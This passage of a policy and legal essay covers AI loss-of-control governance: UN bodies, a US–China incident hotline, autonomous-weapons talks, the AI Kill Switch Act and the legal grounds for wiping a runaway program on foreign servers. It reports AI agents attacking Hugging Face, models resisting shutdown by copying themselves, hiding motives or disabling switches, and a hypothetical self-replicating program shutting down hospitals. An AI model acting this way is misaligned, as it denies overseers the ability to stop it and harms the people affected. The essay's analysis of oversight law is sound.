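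In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel can give states a common set of facts, as the climate panel does, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules. Mail & Guardian argues that African countries need a strong UN role because they mostly use models that others build, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm. The United States has opposed a more powerful body. At the Security Council in September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on* in The Indian Express.

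The Indian Express reports that twenty countries and the European Union have called for human control of AI, possibly through a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign. More than 30 political leaders have backed an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS, but their endorsement does not oblige their countries to join one.

Talks between the United States and China have produced statements supporting human control of AI, but no duties. In its account of the September summit, China said that AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that the planned dialogue and incident channel have no means of enforcement or verification, and compares them to the voluntary measures that the Cold War powers used to avoid misunderstandings. In mid-November, days before the two presidents were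 due to meet again in Shenzhen, the channel was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the two sides to share ways of testing advanced systems. Common tests would help prepare for a treaty, because states must agree on how to measure a danger before they can limit it.

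The United States has agreed with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the UK, to protect the supply chains for AI. The partners say they will cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. This cooperation could later help them enforce a limit on chips, but so far it does not restrict the industry's models. China objected to closed groupings of this kind.

The White House accord of September 2026 applies to developers most directly, because the companies made the promises themselves. They pledged to monitor their models internally, have a team verify the monitoring, use outside auditors and give their boards independent oversight. Trump called these pledges "morally binding". According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the accord does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting.

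According to the same article, the American government has little capacity to check the companies' work. Its main centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the British institute, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. In a network of safety institutes like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose, the United States would have the most to inspect but one of the weaker institutes. China has more legal power over its companies and has sent officials into laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, but it divides the responsibility among several agencies.

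The talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it is to turn broad support into a binding rule. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations at the November review conference of the weapons convention in Geneva. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

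On 21 November, states settled on a weaker mandate. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. But in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, campaigner Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had only agreed to keep talking for a 14th year.

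The experts already had a mandate from 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, so their new mandate to develop the instrument itself goes only a little further. The Red Cross wants the instrument to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Governments would then have to apply the ban to the companies that design such weapons, and a developer could not lawfully sell a drone if it could not predict what the drone would attack.

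States that want a ban sooner could negotiate outside the convention. Other states did this when consensus talks failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and they adopted their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would bind arms developers only in the countries that joined. If the largest military powers stayed out again, their developers could go on building the banned weapons.

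## Legal duties during and after a loss of control

Licences, caps and bans reduce the risk that a developer will lose control of a machine, but they cannot eliminate it. If a developer does lose control, the law can still require people to detect the loss, warn those in danger, stop the machine, keep the evidence, help the affected countries and pay for the damage. States have had a treaty on warnings about nuclear accidents since 1986. The closest equivalents for AI are a planned hotline between the United States and China and a bill in the US Congress.

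### Detection

OpenAI warned Services Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, and up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI's security team had documented the breach. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this part of the delay, because such deadlines normally start when the company becomes aware of an incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. A legislature could prevent this by requiring continuous monitoring, or by starting the deadline period when a careful company would have noticed the incident.

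Victims cannot always detect the harm themselves. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Other countries can detect radiation even if the responsible government does not admit to an accident, but a program that copies files may leave traces only in logs that nobody reads.

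### Warning other countries

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident releases radioactive material that may endanger people across a border, the government must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and promptly pass on any information that would help them limit the harm. Each member must also have a contact point that is always available.

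The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover more than nuclear accidents. Article 16 requires the state of origin to prepare emergency plans, and Article 17 requires it to warn the states at risk without delay.

| | Nuclear convention (1986) | Commission's articles (2001) | US–China channel (2026) | AI Kill Switch Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Binds its members | Not a treaty, but may reflect custom | No published binding text | Bill, not yet law |
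| **Trigger** | Release that may endanger another country | Emergency that may cause physical harm abroad | Undefined "incident" | Listed incidents outside testing |
| **Who warns whom** | Government warns countries at risk and the agency | Government warns countries at risk | Each government warns the other | Company tells its own government |
| **Deadline** | "Forthwith" | "Without delay" | None published | 15 days |

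Trump and Xi agreed on the US–China channel at their September summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI". According to Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, each government should have a way to alert the other quickly when a model from its own country is involved in a serious incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

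The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

Even an informal hotline could prevent a dangerous mistake. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Their 1971 agreement went further than an informal hotline by requiring each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless.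 A similar short agreement on AI would require each government to warn the other and to try to stop the machine.

A hotline between two governments does not help other countries. The Medicare breach, for example, would not have been an incident between the United States and China. Awasthi argues in the Hindustan Times that India should push for a wider reporting system because countries with exposed infrastructure deserve early warning. Lee also thinks the hotline could become a basis for broader arrangements on emergency warnings.

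### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A government can warn other countries about an incident only if it knows about it, and developers usually know before their governments do. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would therefore make companies report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face.

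The bill would require a company to report incidents in which a machine sabotages an order to shut down, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The company would also have to report unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

The 15-day deadline is too long for a report to serve as a warning. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a report after 15 days would have helped investigators but not the victim. California already requires developers to report within 24 hours if a critical incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

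In the Medicare case, 15 days from 12 August would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But OpenAI would have reported to Washington, and the bill does not require the department to tell a foreign government.

The bill may not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a reportable incident must happen outside testing and that the rules apply to systems offered to outsiders. The July attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the bill still applies because the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and because Hugging Face's servers were not part of any controlled test. But the testing exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

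The definition of a covered company has a less obvious gap. A company is covered only if training its system used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices and it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. If only revenue from the particular model counts, a new model would be exempt until at least the following year, although people know least about how new models behave. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

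### Shutting the machine down

Under the bill, companies' main duty would be to maintain, before any emergency, the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down completely. After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, such as suspending some accounts or, in the worst case, a full shutdown. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and that the government would have no universal switch. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other breaches.

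Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough. He also warns, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies might meet the official standard and stop competing on safety. The July attack supports his doubt about speed, because the attack ended a week before OpenAI linked it to its own test. Until then, no official could have known which company to order to stop. The power would be more useful against a machine that caused trouble for weeks, or a company that wanted to keep a profitable model running.

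An emergency order would also bind only the company, not the businesses hosting copies of the model elsewhere.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

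A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. In September Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill largely avoids this objection because its financial thresholds are high.

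### Evidence and help for victims

Shutting down a machine can destroy evidence. If staff wipe the servers, investigators may never learn why the machine escaped or prove who built it. Keeping a copy preserves that evidence, but someone could steal or restart it. The House bill would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and would let officials inspect the company to check. But the duty starts only with the order, and the company may have deleted its logs by then. It would be safer to start the duty when staff first suspect an incident and to require them to keep the copy offline.

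Foreign victims also need access to this evidence. After an air crash, the country where it happened normally leads the investigation and must protect the wreckage. Australia could likewise examine its own portal, but the best evidence about the Medicare breach was on OpenAI's computers in another country. An AI treaty would have to give the victim's investigators a right to see the developer's records.

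A second nuclear treaty, adopted in 1986, lets a country ask for experts and equipment in an emergency, but the countries it asks need only decide promptly whether they can help. An AI developer's home country should owe more, because the developer may be the only one who knows how to recognise a copy of the machine or which passwords it has stolen. The Commission's articles require the state of origin to share all relevant information during an emergency, but let it withhold industrial secrets and data vital to its national security. This exception could cover the information that victims need to find copies of the machine.

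Compensation normally comes last, and the duty to pay it is worth little without insurance or funds like those that states arranged for nuclear and oil accidents.

### A machine on another country's servers

Suppose a developer in state A loses control of a program, which copies itself onto 400 rented servers in state B and starts shutting down hospitals in state C. C's government finds a way to wipe the servers remotely. Doing so without B's permission would probably violate B's sovereignty, so C needs a legal justification.

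| Justification | What C must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | B's government agreed to the operation | B may refuse or answer too late |
| Countermeasures | B has broken a duty it owes to C | B may have done nothing wrong |
| Necessity | C has no other way to avert a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest | C may have alternatives, or copies may exist elsewhere |
| Self-defence | C has suffered an armed attack and needs to use force to stop it | Nobody ordered the attack |

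Consent is the simplest solution. It must come from B's government, because neither the owner of a data centre nor A can waive B's sovereignty. If B allows C to wipe the 400 servers and C wipes 4,000, B's consent does not cover the rest. B could also order the hosting company to switch off the servers, so that C would not have to enter them. States could agree in advance on how to request such help, which would save time in an emergency.

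If B refuses, C could consider countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop or repair a breach. They must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. C would normally have to call on B to comply first, though it may skip some of the formalities if the matter is urgent.

B did not build or release the program, and it may not have known that the program was on its territory. C would have a better case once it had warned B and B had done nothing, because B would be knowingly letting its territory be used against C. But B could still deny that due diligence is a binding duty online. If A had breached its own duty to supervise the developer, C could take countermeasures against A, such as suspending a trade commitment. A's breach would not justify entering servers in B, however. Pressure on A is also useless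 if A cannot stop the program either.

C can plead necessity even if B has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility, C's act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of B or of the international community, and C must not have contributed to the situation. The Netherlands and Germany have stated that necessity can justify some cyber operations.

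Working hospitals are clearly an essential interest, and they are already in danger. C's plea of necessity would still fail if C could protect the hospitals by disconnecting them from the internet for a few days, even if that were more expensive. It might also fail if the same 400 servers ran B's power grid, or if copies in 30 other countries would continue the attack anyway. C's case would be weaker if it acted before any harm occurred. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly because the environmental dangers were uncertain.

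The Commission's commentary treats the *Torrey Canyon* as an example of necessity. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside its territorial waters, to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Two years later, states adopted a treaty that lets coastal countries act against ships on the high seas that threaten them with serious oil pollution. They must consult the ship's home country first, except in extreme urgency, and pay for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. A similar treaty for AI could give C permission in advance. States would give up more, however, because the servers are inside B, while the high seas belong to nobody.

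Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, the Commission's articles leave open whether C must compensate B for its losses, such as other customers' deleted files. It would be reasonable for C to pay B promptly and recover the money from A's developer.

C would need to rely on self-defence to use force, such as bombing the data centre. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that uses it must report to the Security Council. The attack must be serious, and the force must be necessary and proportionate. Hundreds of deaths in C's hospitals could be as serious as an ordinary armed attack, but reading files on a statistics portal could not.

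It is less clear whether an armed attack can happen by accident. In a 2003 case about attacks on ships in the Persian Gulf, the International Court of Justice considered whether those responsible had specifically intended to harm American vessels. The Charter does not mention intention, and a victim may have no time to find out whether anyone meant to attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) examines how intention and causation affect the legality of force involving AI.

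C would also have to justify using force in B, which had not attacked it. Some states claim a right to use force against armed groups in another country if its government is unwilling or unable to stop them. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, notes that this reading of self-defence is controversial. Applying it here would be even more so, because a runaway program is not a group of people. B's refusal to act would help C's argument, but C would still have to show that force was necessary. According to Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, this depends on whether the victim has any reasonable alternative. C could wipe the servers remotely, so it could not justify bombing them.

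The Security Council could authorise action against the servers without deciding who had attacked whom, because its powers cover any threat to the peace. But any of its five permanent members could veto such action, including one whose own developer had lost control of the machine.

### When nobody can stop the machine

A duty to stop a machine seems pointless if nobody can stop it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that clever models may resist being switched off by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and reports that models have already tried all three. If a judge fined a developer for failing to stop a machine that could not be stopped, the fine would punish the developer without changing anything.

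However, the developer may have broken the law before it lost the ability to stop the machine. If the law requires a working means of shutdown, a developer breaches it by running a machine without one. Suppose a company covered by the House bill started such a machine on 1 March and lost control of it on 1 June. By then the company would have been in breach for 92 days and could owe up to $184 million, even if nothing it did after 1 June could have helped.

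The law of state responsibility supports this reasoning. A state can plead force majeure if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to perform a duty. It cannot use this defence if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. Albader (2023) argues in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* that the defence could never excuse breaches of the laws of war through unintended harm by autonomous weapons. A government that launched a cyber weapon knowing it had no way to recall it would find it especially hard to claim that it had not accepted the risk.

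This argument is weaker if the developer installed a switch, tested it thoroughly and lost control anyway. A law that required only reasonable care would excuse the developer, while a law that required the switch to work would not. The stricter law would give developers a reason not to build a machine if they doubted the switch. But the switch is hard to judge in advance, because a machine that hides its motives could let people switch it off in tests and resist later.

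A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy of a model would in effect ban the release of advanced open-weight models. The House bill does not clearly impose that requirement. It covers systems that a company operates and offers through a hosted service or "similar mechanism", and publishing a file for download may not qualify.

A developer that cannot stop its machine still has its other duties. It can still warn hospitals, explain how to recognise copies of the machine, hand over its records and pay compensation. Hospitals that receive a warning can disconnect their equipment before the machine reaches them.
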